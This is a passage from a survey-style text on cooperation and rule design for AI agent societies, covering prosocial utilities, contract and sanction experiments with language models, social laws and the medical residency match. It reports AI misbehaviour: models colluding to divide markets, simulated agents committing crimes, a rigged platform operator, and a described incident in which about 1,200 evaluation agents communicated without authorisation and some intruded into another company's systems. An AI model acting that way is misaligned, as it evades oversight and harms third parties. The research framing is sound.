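Wolpert and Tumer's agents have no interests apart from the utility the designer calculates for them. A prosocial agent values its own payoff but also gives weight to the payoffs of others. In the two-player case, its utility is its own payoff plus w times the other player's. It is purely selfish if w is 0 and values both payoffs equally if w is 1.

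In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is more than 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is more than 1/4. Cooperation is therefore the dominant choice when w is more than 2/3. An agent with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 would defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector.

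Such agents cooperate without fines or payments, which makes them attractive where contracts are hard to enforce. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that in some situations no contract can replace these agents.

### The incomplete-contract theorem

Their argument builds on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart helped develop. Contracts leave gaps because no one can foresee every situation, and because some facts are obvious to both parties but impossible to prove to a court. For instance, if two firms' agents agree to write a program together, each may see that the other is doing careless work but be unable to prove it.

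In the theorem, the world may be in any of several states, which determine what each action is worth. A mechanism can distinguish some states but not others, and must apply the same rules in states it can't distinguish. The theorem assumes that under every available mechanism, there is a positive probability that no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It follows that self-interested agents fall short of the highest possible total on average, even if they always find the best equilibrium. The expected loss is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any suboptimal outcome.

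The theorem's premise is that none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium, so it follows almost immediately that agents who play an equilibrium will not reach them. Whether the theorem matters therefore depends on how often the premise holds, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues give two conditions under which it does.

Paying agents to cooperate can fail for two reasons. First, defection may leave no evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player gains 2 by defecting, a promise to pay 2.5 for cooperation makes cooperating the better choice. But if the record looks the same whether or not the player cooperates, the player receives the same payment either way and still gains 2 by defecting. Second, payments may be limited. A payment capped at 0.5, for example, can't offset the gain of 2.

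Huang, Tharas and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply if contracts can cover everything relevant, or if payments tied to the right outcome can be as large as necessary. A gap in the contract also doesn't by itself make the loss unavoidable. Even if no one can prove how hard each agent worked, a customer may be able to test the finished program and pay neither agent if it fails. The first version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss, while the conference abstract uses the phrase "no common mechanism". Both phrases are broader than the theorem, which covers only mechanisms that satisfy its premise.

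If agents care enough about the total, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium, but they have to know which outcome is best in the current state, and the contract lacks that information. The best outcome may also be only one of several equilibria, as with the ten users who could all be stuck on the expensive line.

### Experiments with hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang, Tharas and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, play social dilemmas in which each player chose an action and an effort level. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. Before choosing, the agents could negotiate either an unenforced contract in ordinary language or one that a program enforced. Contracts could refer to the action but not to the effort. The table gives the percentage of games based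 on the prisoner's dilemma that ended with the highest total payoff.

| Contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

In games with hidden effort, prosocial agents did far better than selfish ones even when a program enforced the contract. In the simpler games without hidden effort, the difference under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The theory predicts this pattern.

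However, the prosocial agents had an instruction to maximise the group's payoff and a table showing how to do it, so their near-perfect scores mainly show that the models follow such instructions. More surprisingly, agents without an instruction about their goals (middle column) usually reached the best outcome after agreeing on a contract, even if nothing enforced it and it couldn't mention effort. Their prompt included an instruction to honour the agreement, so this may again be obedience, but it suggests that a promise and a reminder to keep it achieve much of what prosociality does.

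The scores also exaggerate how much selfishness has to reduce the agents' total payoff. In one scenario, two companies decide whether to enforce safeguards on their AI models, and how much effort to put in. Once a contract makes both enforce them, the paper's payoff formula gives each company 46 points if both make a high effort and 18 if both make a low effort. If only one makes a high effort, it gets 25 and the other gets 60. Two selfish companies can't sustain the best total of 92, but they have an equilibrium in which one makes a high effort and the other a low effort, for a total of 85. The unavoidable loss is therefore 7 points, though the division is very unequal. The table counts this equilibrium as a failure, just like an outcome that loses much more.

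Actual losses were larger than that. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent as much as prosocial agents without contracts. Some of the shortfall may come from agents failing to settle who would work hard, since each has a reason to leave it to the other.

In a second experiment, five agents fished in a lake that could hold 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit. If each agent caught 10 tons a month, together they could take 600 tons in a year. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average. Unenforced agreements raised it by about 30 tons, while enforced contracts didn't raise it.

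This result is useful to a designer but gives the theorem little support, because a simple contract limiting everyone to 10 tons would have been enough. The agents wrote bad contracts instead, often setting the limit far too low. When a contract was clearly wasteful, they revised it in only 12 per cent of the rounds. In another version, closer to the theorem's premise, the fish multiplied by 1.5 or 2.5 at random, and prosocial agents still caught about 109 tons more than selfish ones.

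### Who makes the agents prosocial?

Language models aren't reliably prosocial by default. Huang, Tharas and colleagues had the five models play without contracts or instructions about their goals, and estimated from their play how much weight each gave to the group's total. Converted to w, the estimate was about 0.8 for GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, and 0.1 or less for the other four. Only GPT-4o was above the 2/3 needed in the prisoner's dilemma.

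A designer who owns all the agents can add a sentence to their prompts, as in these experiments, or train the models to be prosocial. In an open marketplace, the agents' owners decide whether to do this, and they have reasons not to. If an assistant gives up the best meeting room because a stranger's meeting is more urgent, its owner may well prefer a more loyal assistant. Model developers have more influence, since many owners use the same few models, but an owner can still write a selfish prompt or choose another model.

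The designer also has to decide whose payoffs count. If the two sellers in the price cartel each give enough weight to the other's profit, keeping the high price becomes their dominant choice, even without a private meeting. Agents that are generous to each other can still harm people outside the game, such as the buyers here. If the sellers give weight to the buyers' gains as well, the designer has to choose a common scale for those gains and the sellers' profits, which is the same choice that defining G requires.

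Even when no one is left out, concern for others can make an equilibrium worse. Huang, Tharas and colleagues cite work by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, who found that altruism can be harmful in congestion games with a finite number of agents. This can happen with the ten users on the expensive line. A selfish user is indifferent between staying and moving alone, but an altruist prefers to stay because moving alone would raise the others' bills. Huang, Tharas and colleagues reply that congestion games are not social dilemmas, since no action is always the cooperative one. The finding therefore doesn't contradict their theorem, but designers of traffic or computer networks still have to worry about the effect.

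### Exploitation and competition

A prosocial agent with w above 2/3 cooperates with everyone, even those that exploit it. Against a selfish player, it gets 0 and the other player gets 5. Huang, Tharas and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a group to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and prompts, and deal only with those that are verifiably prosocial. But an agent may not follow its prompt, and its owner could change the prompt after the inspection.

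Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a fraction p of agents are prosocial, the rest are selfish, and pairs meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once. A prosocial agent earns 3p on average, while a selfish one earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is always higher. If owners switch to whichever type earns more, prosocial agents will disappear, even though a wholly prosocial population would earn three times as much as a wholly selfish one. Something similar happened in the CoopEval simulation, where GPT-4o died out without a mechanism to support cooperation.

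The result changes if prosocial agents can find each other. If agents play half of their games against their own type and the other half against random partners, prosocial agents earn 1.5 + 1.5p and selfish ones earn 1 + 2p. Prosocial agents earn more as long as any selfish agents remain, so prosociality spreads. Matching agents this way requires a reliable test of an agent's type or a record of its past behaviour. Prosociality can make up for gaps in the rules, but it seems to need supporting rules to survive in an open system.

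The selfish agents in this calculation never learn to pass as prosocial. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers generally neglect such adaptation because they train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't respond. In their imagined example, reservation programs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants overbook in response, and people can't get a table even though many are empty. Each program does what its designer specified. By the same reasoning, an agent that does well among cooperative partners in a test may do badly once others have learned how it behaves. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the experiments in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* don't settle it because no owner could replace an agent during a run.

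### A marketplace of self-interested agents

If prosocial agents are hard to obtain and keep, it matters how well selfish ones can do with good rules. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own utility and told that it had no obligation to cooperate. It could produce only one of three goods, losing 1 unit of utility for each unit it produced and gaining 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. Agents had to barter, and either side could take the other's goods without delivering its own.

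The market ran for 200 rounds, during which Ng and Shen added 16 programs that always cheated. By the end, these made up almost half of the participants. The table shows the total utility of an average honest agent, meaning one that wasn't among the added cheats.

| Mechanism | Total utility | Compared with messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 | +29% |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 1,352 | +12% |
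| Automatic regulator | 1,288 | +7% |
| Messages only | 1,209 | |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 | −30% |
| Paying to punish others | 685 | −43% |

The market survived even when agents could only send messages and remember how partners had behaved. Selfishness alone therefore didn't destroy it, probably because the agents dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly. Four of the seven mechanisms left honest agents worse off than having no mechanism. Contracts ranked first in CoopEval but did poorly here. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. The mediator was simpler to use and prevented all cheating if both sides chose it.

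Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Their later test gives an idea of how much results can vary. In it, they replaced the fixed cheats in the mediated market with language-model agents, and improved the new agents' instructions over six versions. The most effective instructions reduced honest agents' utility by 13 per cent, but the first set coincided with a rise of 14 per cent.

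The study doesn't test the incomplete-contract theorem. The simulator could detect whether each agent had delivered its goods, so the mediator could enforce everything that mattered in a trade, and the theorem's premise didn't hold. The study also included no prosocial agents, although Ng and Shen suggest combining them with the mediator in future work. Goods of hidden quality, like the used cars in the earlier example, would make a better test. The mediator could then guarantee that a seller delivers something, but the seller would have a reason to deliver something good only if it cared about the buyer or its own reputation.

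## Norms, sanctions and institutions

In Ng and Shen's market, the mediator made cheating impossible, while the contracts only penalised it afterwards. A designer has the same choice with any rule that agents would gain by breaking. Unlike a toll, which lets agents take an action if they pay for it, a rule forbids the action, so someone has to decide what happens if an agent tries it anyway.

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour that agents may follow or break. A convention, such as driving on the right, is a norm that picks one of several workable options, so agents want to follow it as long as the others do. A social law is a set of restrictions that a designer places on agents in advance. Regimentation enforces a norm by making the forbidden action impossible, while a sanction penalises the action afterwards. A car park uses regimentation if a barrier stops drivers from leaving without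 paying, and sanctions if it fines them after they leave.

An institution is a wider system of rules and enforcement. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a system that informs agents which rules apply and tracks who may do what. It may also block actions, change incentives and determine what happens after a block. Institutions also give actions meaning. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) builds on the philosopher John Searle's "counts-as" rules, under which a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union. A vote can likewise count as changing a rule, so an institution can include rules about who may change its rules.

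### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever they met might do little else. But if every robot keeps to the right of the path, there are no head-on collisions, and each programmer can rely on this without knowing anything about the other programs.

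Forbidding all movement would also prevent collisions, so a good law has to leave agents enough freedom. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can legally get from any important state to any other, whatever legal actions the other agents take. The reservation rule for warehouse robots fails this test because it can leave two robots stuck.

Researchers have worked out several traffic laws for robots on a square grid. The simplest makes all robots follow one winding route through every cell. This prevents collisions even if the robots can't sense each other, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the cell next to it.

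A better law requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. The robots use a network of one-way main roads, give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and follow special rules in the blocks between the roads. If a journey would take t steps on an empty grid, a robot can complete it in about t + 2n steps, provided that the grid is large and the robots are few, so a journey of n steps takes at most about three times as long. Each robot still decides where to go and in what order.

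Restricting what agents may do can increase what each can achieve. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) gives a small example in which agents may move in any direction, so none can be sure of avoiding a collision and the most any agent can guarantee itself is 0. If a law allows only clockwise movement, every agent reaches its destination and gets 1.

### How hard it is to find a law

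Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The difficulty comes from conflicts between restrictions. Suppose an agent can do each step of a job in three ways, and each way works only if the law forbids some conflicting action. But another step may need the forbidden action. With 30 pairs of conflicting actions, there are more than a billion ways to choose which action in each pair to forbid. The proof shows that a fast method for such cases would also quickly solve a well-known problem in logic, which asks whether a list of conditions can all be true at once.

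This difficulty matters less because the designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts. Some cases are also easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz found a fast method for agents whose state divides into a few parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, if only a few laws affect each part. *Determination of Social Laws for Multiagent Mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds traffic laws for any network that stays connected when any one junction closes.

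If several laws would work, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) recommends one that restricts agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their goals or abilities change. A law may also set different rules for different agents. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (Tennenholtz and Madmon) describes simulations of roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars, where imposing some restrictions only on the human drivers could substantially reduce congestion.

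All this assumes that agents obey. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that an agent may do better by breaking a law that everyone else follows. Shoham and Tennenholtz themselves raised the question of rogue agents, and *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still calls it urgent. The objection matters little for a rule like keeping right, since a robot that keeps left is likely to crash. But it defeats a law requiring players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, unless something enforces it.

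### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty on detection is S. An agent that cares only about its expected payoff will obey if

p × S > g.

A penalty deters defection if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from defecting. The economist Gary Becker based his 1968 theory of crime on this reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so if the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the penalty must exceed 2/0.4 = 5. With a penalty of 6, defecting yields 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.6 on average, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector gains only 1, so the same penalty deters that too, and cooperating becomes the dominant choice.

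| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |

Large penalties can't always make up for poor detection. An agent can't pay more than it has, and its owner may abandon the account and open another. Slow detection also means that the penalty must be larger to deter defection. If the chance of detection over five rounds is 40 per cent, and a defector whose partner keeps cooperating gains 10 in that time, the penalty must exceed 25.

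Mistakes weaken deterrence as well. If the enforcer also punishes innocent players 10 per cent of the time, defecting raises the chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40 per cent. The penalty must then exceed 2/0.3, or about 6.7, to deter defection.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research showing that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does, whereas in the formula the two are interchangeable.

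### Ostrom's self-governed commons

Unlike the hypothetical herders who overgraze their pasture, many real communities can make rules for themselves, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, farmers could send only as many cows to the common pasture in summer as they could feed over the winter, and anyone could check this by counting cows.

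Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, it was clear who had the right to use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users could take part in changing the rules. Monitors were users themselves or answered to other users. Sanctions started small and grew with repeated offences, and users had cheap ways to settle disputes.

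Small fines can satisfy the deterrence condition when neighbours watch each other closely, because detection is likely. A light first penalty also does less damage when someone has made an honest mistake.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. A limit on cows is an operational rule, the procedure a village meeting uses to set the limit is a collective-choice rule, and a rule about who may attend the meeting is a constitutional rule.

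It is uncertain how far these findings apply to software. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that owners can copy, replace or rename an agent, which undermines reputation and makes sanctions hard to apply. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the people or organisations that run the agents accountable, supported by records of what each agent did.

### A written prohibition and enforced sanctions

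*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop language models from dividing up a market. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. In an earlier experiment of this kind, each firm came to specialise in the product it could make more cheaply and left the other to its rival.

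The new experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts included a written "constitution" that forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the output figures after each round and applied published sanctions, which rose from a warning through fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit to suspension from the market. Firms could earn back their good standing.

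The two firms ran on the same model or on two different ones, chosen from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each arrangement had 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4. They based the score on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the single-round equilibrium.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs with severe collusion (score 4) |
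|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The prohibition lowered it for four and raised it for two, including the pair of GPT-5 Mini firms, whose score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The difference is large, but the program punished the same two features that the score measures, specialisation and dominance. The result therefore shows that firms changed the behaviour they were fined for, but not necessarily that buyers benefited. In the earlier experiment, the price was 100 minus half the total output, and firms often made about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. These figures imply a price of 57.5, compared with about 63.3 in the single-round equilibrium. Such firms would score 4, for severe collusion, even though buyers would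 pay less than in that equilibrium.

Total profits were 16 per cent lower with sanctions than without rules, though the fines themselves may account for part of the difference. The sanctions reduced the behaviour but did not fully deter it. There were 427 fines over the 90 runs, and only nine runs had no warning or penalty.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, gives the theory behind the experiment. It argues that capable agents may treat written instructions as non-binding when under pressure to reach a goal, so designers should build environments in which complying is the agent's best choice.

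### When a written rule was enough

Abdullah X's experiment is a good reason not to generalise from the failed prohibition. An agent had a confidential file and a task for a specialist, either in its own organisation or a more rewarding one outside. It normally needed approval before sending the file outside. The experiment included 384 runs of each arrangement, with four models.

| Arrangement | Runs with a violation |
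|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| Program that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Program that checks the original permission and any approvals | 0 |

There were no violations under either the detailed written rule or the better of the two enforcement programs, and both did better than enforcement based on unreliable information. Agents given the written rule never tried to break it, whereas the program blocked forbidden attempts in 51 runs. In 44 of those runs, the agent went on to finish the task legally.

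The written rule may have worked here because it was clear and obeying it required little sacrifice. It covered a single action by a single agent, and the approved outside route yielded 9 instead of 10. The market prohibition was vaguer, since it covered a pattern that two firms create together over many rounds. The studies also used different models, so this explanation needs a test that changes only the rule's clarity or the sacrifice it requires.

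### Agents that write their own laws

Researchers wrote the rules in both experiments, but Rehm (2026) let agents write them in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. The study used a version of GovSim, the simulated commons in which 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario had originally collapsed. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needed 7 units of fish per round, and the fish left in the lake doubled each round, up to the lake's capacity.

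After fishing, agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed its effects, the agents voted, and laws that won a majority applied automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member. Eight models played each version five times. The table shows how often the community completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

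| Lake | Sustainable catch by the end | Catch five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severely shrinking | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful lake is promising but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons. Making laws didn't noticeably help when fish were scarce.

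By the end, the severely shrinking lake could feed only four agents. Agents often proposed removing someone, but these proposals rarely passed. Across all three lakes, proposals whose preview named the member to be removed passed 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for catch limits. When one agent could pass laws alone, success in the severely shrinking lake rose to 15 per cent, but the rise could be due to chance.

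Two other changes each raised it to 27.5 per cent. When the models could reason at greater length, all 11 successful communities removed at least one member. When the community had a reserve of 100 units, 10 of the 11 successful communities kept all five members. These results score the same on Rehm's measure because removed members don't count as starving. If G includes keeping everyone in the community, the reserve was far better.

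The votes also depended on how the software presented a law. In a separate test, agents approved one law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would come later and the preview showed no effect. The gap remained even when agents could read the full program. A majority vote is therefore weak evidence that agents have understood and accepted a law.

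Rehm's agents also had an advantage over Ostrom's villagers, because software enforced every law perfectly without requiring effort or resources from them. The agents still struggled to choose the right laws in time.

### Refusing and punishing crimes in a rebuilt town

Nothing enforced the rules in the original Emergence World town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and compared regimentation with sanctions. In some runs, software blocked every attempt at punching, intimidation, theft or arson. In others, agents could report a crime after it happened, and a proven report brought a penalty.

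Refusal blocked 341 attempts and prevented every crime in the 18 runs that used it with their own system. Regimentation should do this if the software works, whatever the agents want. But in one run most agents ran out of energy and died, so refusal didn't guarantee a thriving town.

Sanctions worked much less well. When agents could report crimes only at the police station, they rarely did, and towns with sanctions had more crimes than those without. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. The researchers then compared two kinds of proof over five runs each.

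| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Reports proven | 42% | 92% |
| Crimes in total | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than the main offender | 28 | 11 |

Better proof may have deterred the other agents, but their prompts also included the statement that proof was certain, which alone could have deterred them. Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The main offender, which was prompted to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

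The penalties didn't meet the deterrence condition, so this is not strong evidence against deterrence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. At that reporting rate, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points even if proof were certain. An agent that values conflict for its own sake would need a larger penalty, and no loss of influence would deter an agent that doesn't care about influence.

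Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed CoordX, the system they tested, so they have an interest in its success. They published their hypotheses before each study and reported every run, which reduces this concern. The tests were also limited to agents using one Grok model. These agents had no means of attacking CoordX itself, so the results don't show how secure it is.

### Gaps in the rules

Regimentation stops only the actions that its rules cover. In one version of the rebuilt town, software allowed only a limited number of each crime. In one run, agents reached the limit on intimidation and turned to punching. Software can block punching because it has its own command, but it can't reliably detect when a permitted message is misleading.

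Sanctions, like contracts, can leave gaps. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing. Prosocial agents may fill some gaps in both cases, but a designer who relies only on enforcement has to find the gaps and revise the rules.

Broader rules leave fewer gaps but may block useful actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed only 4 of the town's 39 tools, all of them for crimes, and didn't measure what honest agents might lose under a broader ban.

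### Watching the enforcers

Enforcement takes effort and can be dangerous, so agents may prefer to leave it to others. In the rebuilt town, criminals attacked agents who had reported them. Reporting is therefore also a social dilemma, since everyone benefits from it but the reporter does the work and takes the risk.

An enforcer may also be dishonest. In the last of their studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which operated the platform. When the operator was honest, its software blocked every attempted crime. When the researchers programmed the operator to favour its own agents, those agents committed 71 crimes. The operator upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against other organisations' agents.

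The victims didn't adapt. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, and nobody proposed removing any of the dishonest organisation's agents.

CoordX prevented all of these abuses by letting every organisation check actions against its own copy of the record. An action went ahead only if all the other organisations accepted it. This protects against an organisation that approves its own agents' crimes, but it also gives each organisation a veto. A dishonest organisation could use its veto to block its rivals' legitimate actions, and the experiment didn't test this case.

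### Unplanned organisation

Agents may also organise themselves in ways the rules don't cover. Törnberg's main example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

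Formal rules can encourage collusion. Törnberg proposes that AI agents who want to publish research should first have to review the work of others, but this gives them a reason to write superficial reviews or trade favourable ones. Public records help overseers watch agents, but they also help agents coordinate. The pricing programs that learned to collude, for instance, could punish a price cut only because they could see each other's prices.

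Törnberg concludes that designers should test rules experimentally by giving matched groups of agents different rules and watching for informal practices as well as the intended results. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers built on these principles, but offers no results from it yet. Such experiments can show whether agents serve a stated goal under given rules, but people still have to decide whether the goal is legitimate.

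## Refinement by people and attempts to automate it

Designers of multi-agent systems rarely get the rules right the first time, so they usually run a version, watch for behaviour they don't want, change something and run it again. In the rebuilt Emergence World town, for example, agents rarely reported crimes when they had to go to the police station, so the researchers let them report from anywhere. Tolls, private utilities and sanctions all need some of this work, because somebody has to check whether the agents respond as the theory assumes.

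### The complaint about hand-tuning

In 1999, Wolpert and Tumer criticised the usual way of building large distributed systems, in which engineers first model the behaviour of the whole system, then adjust the interactions between its parts by hand until the parts work together. They wrote that this takes a great deal of labour, often produces fragile systems, and yields techniques that are of little use elsewhere.

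The work grows quickly with the number of agents because any pair may interact badly, and ten agents form 45 pairs while a hundred form 4,950. Testing under too few conditions can also miss problems. In Braess's network, a planner who tested the new road only in light traffic would have kept it.

Wolpert and Tumer wanted agents to learn to do most of the adjusting themselves, so that a designer would not have to "get the details exactly right or else". The wonderful life utility achieved much of this in the seven-night bar problem. A person still had to choose G and specify which agents influence which, although in the leader-follower experiment a program corrected a wrong guess about those influences during the run.

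### The case for experiment

Edmonds and Bryson (2004) argue in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* that trial and error is unavoidable. They were criticising researchers who try to derive a system from a formal specification, not Wolpert and Tumer, but their argument applies to any attempt to get a design right without running it.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If the question is limited to the first n programs and the first n inputs, a correct program exists for every n, since it only has to look up the answer in a finite table. A general method for turning specifications into programs could produce this table for any n, which would solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists. There is also no general method for checking a finished program against its specification,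 because testing every possible table with it would eventually find the correct one.

Even very simple agents can cause this difficulty. In Edmonds and Bryson's example, each agent holds a number that rises by 1 at every step. The agent can give units to other agents, and it chooses its next plan by testing whether some agent's number is zero. Systems of these agents can carry out any computation, so no procedure can answer every question about what they will do.

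These results rule out a general method, but a designer needs a proof for only one system. The reservation rule for warehouse robots, for instance, provably prevents collisions. Edmonds and Bryson's practical argument therefore matters more. They point out that a new system changes the world it enters, so its specification may be out of date as soon as people start using it. A program that detects fraud leads criminals to try different frauds. They also reject advice to keep systems to about ten simple agents that communicate little, because such systems couldn't cope with the open environments where people want to use them.

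Edmonds and Bryson cite an adage that programming is 10 per cent design and implementation and 90 per cent debugging, and expect design's share to be even smaller for multi-agent systems. They recommend treating a design as a source of hypotheses to test, and building in redundancy, with several different processes for the same job in case one fails. Their argument gives a reason to expect that some of the labour Wolpert and Tumer complained about will always be necessary.

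### The medical match

The best-documented case of such work is a market used by people, the national clearinghouse through which new doctors in the United States get their first hospital jobs, called residencies. The economist Alvin Roth led its redesign in the 1990s. In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) compares the work to building a bridge. A simple model with gravity and perfectly rigid beams is a good start, but the engineer also has to deal with soil, wind and metal.

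Hospitals used to compete for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, they were hiring students two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts until a fixed date, which stopped the early offers. But students with an offer from one hospital and a place on another's waiting list then delayed their answers as long as possible, which led to rushed decisions and broken promises at the deadline. After several more rule changes failed, the profession set up a clearinghouse in the early 1950s. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a fixed procedure matched them.

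Theory explains why a good procedure works. A match is stable if no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If a match is unstable, such a pair has a reason to make a private deal. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 that the following procedure always gives a stable match in a simple market:

1. Each student applies to their first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has places for and rejects the rest.
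3. Each rejected student applies to their next choice, and hospitals again keep the best applicants they have seen so far.
4. The procedure ends when there are no new applications.

If a student prefers another hospital to the one they got, that hospital has already rejected them in favour of people it prefers, so the two won't make a private deal. When students make the offers, each gets the best job they could have in any stable match, and honest ranking is a dominant strategy for them. If hospitals make the offers instead, as they did in the original clearinghouse, students get their worst stable match. No stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides.

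Evidence from other markets suggested that stability matters in practice. In Britain, both regional clearinghouses that produced stable matches survived, while four of the six that didn't were abandoned. Newcastle's unstable procedure multiplied the two sides' rankings of each other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A hospital and a student who ranked each other fourth had a product of 16, so they would probably be matched with others even if both preferred each other.

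But the regions differed in other ways. To isolate the procedure's effect, John Kagel and Roth had groups of 12 people play a hiring game for money, with a charge for matching early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, half the groups got Newcastle's procedure and half got the stable one from Edinburgh. Early matching declined under the stable procedure but not under Newcastle's.

The theory couldn't settle how to handle couples. About 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were looking for two jobs near each other, and when couples take part there may be no stable match. Suppose two hospitals, City and Lake, have one post each. Ann and Bob are a couple who will accept only a post at City for Ann and one at Lake for Bob. Carla prefers City to Lake. City prefers Ann to Carla, and Lake prefers Carla to Bob. If the couple get the posts, Lake and Carla would rather have each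 other. If Carla takes the post at Lake, Ann won't stay at City without Bob at Lake, so City is empty and Carla would rather go there. If she does, Lake is empty and City still prefers Ann, so the couple can take both posts again, and no match is stable.

In an early attempt to accommodate couples, the clearinghouse asked each couple to name a leading member. It matched that person first, then looked for a job nearby for the other. Many couples made their own arrangements instead, but came back after a rule change let them rank pairs of jobs.

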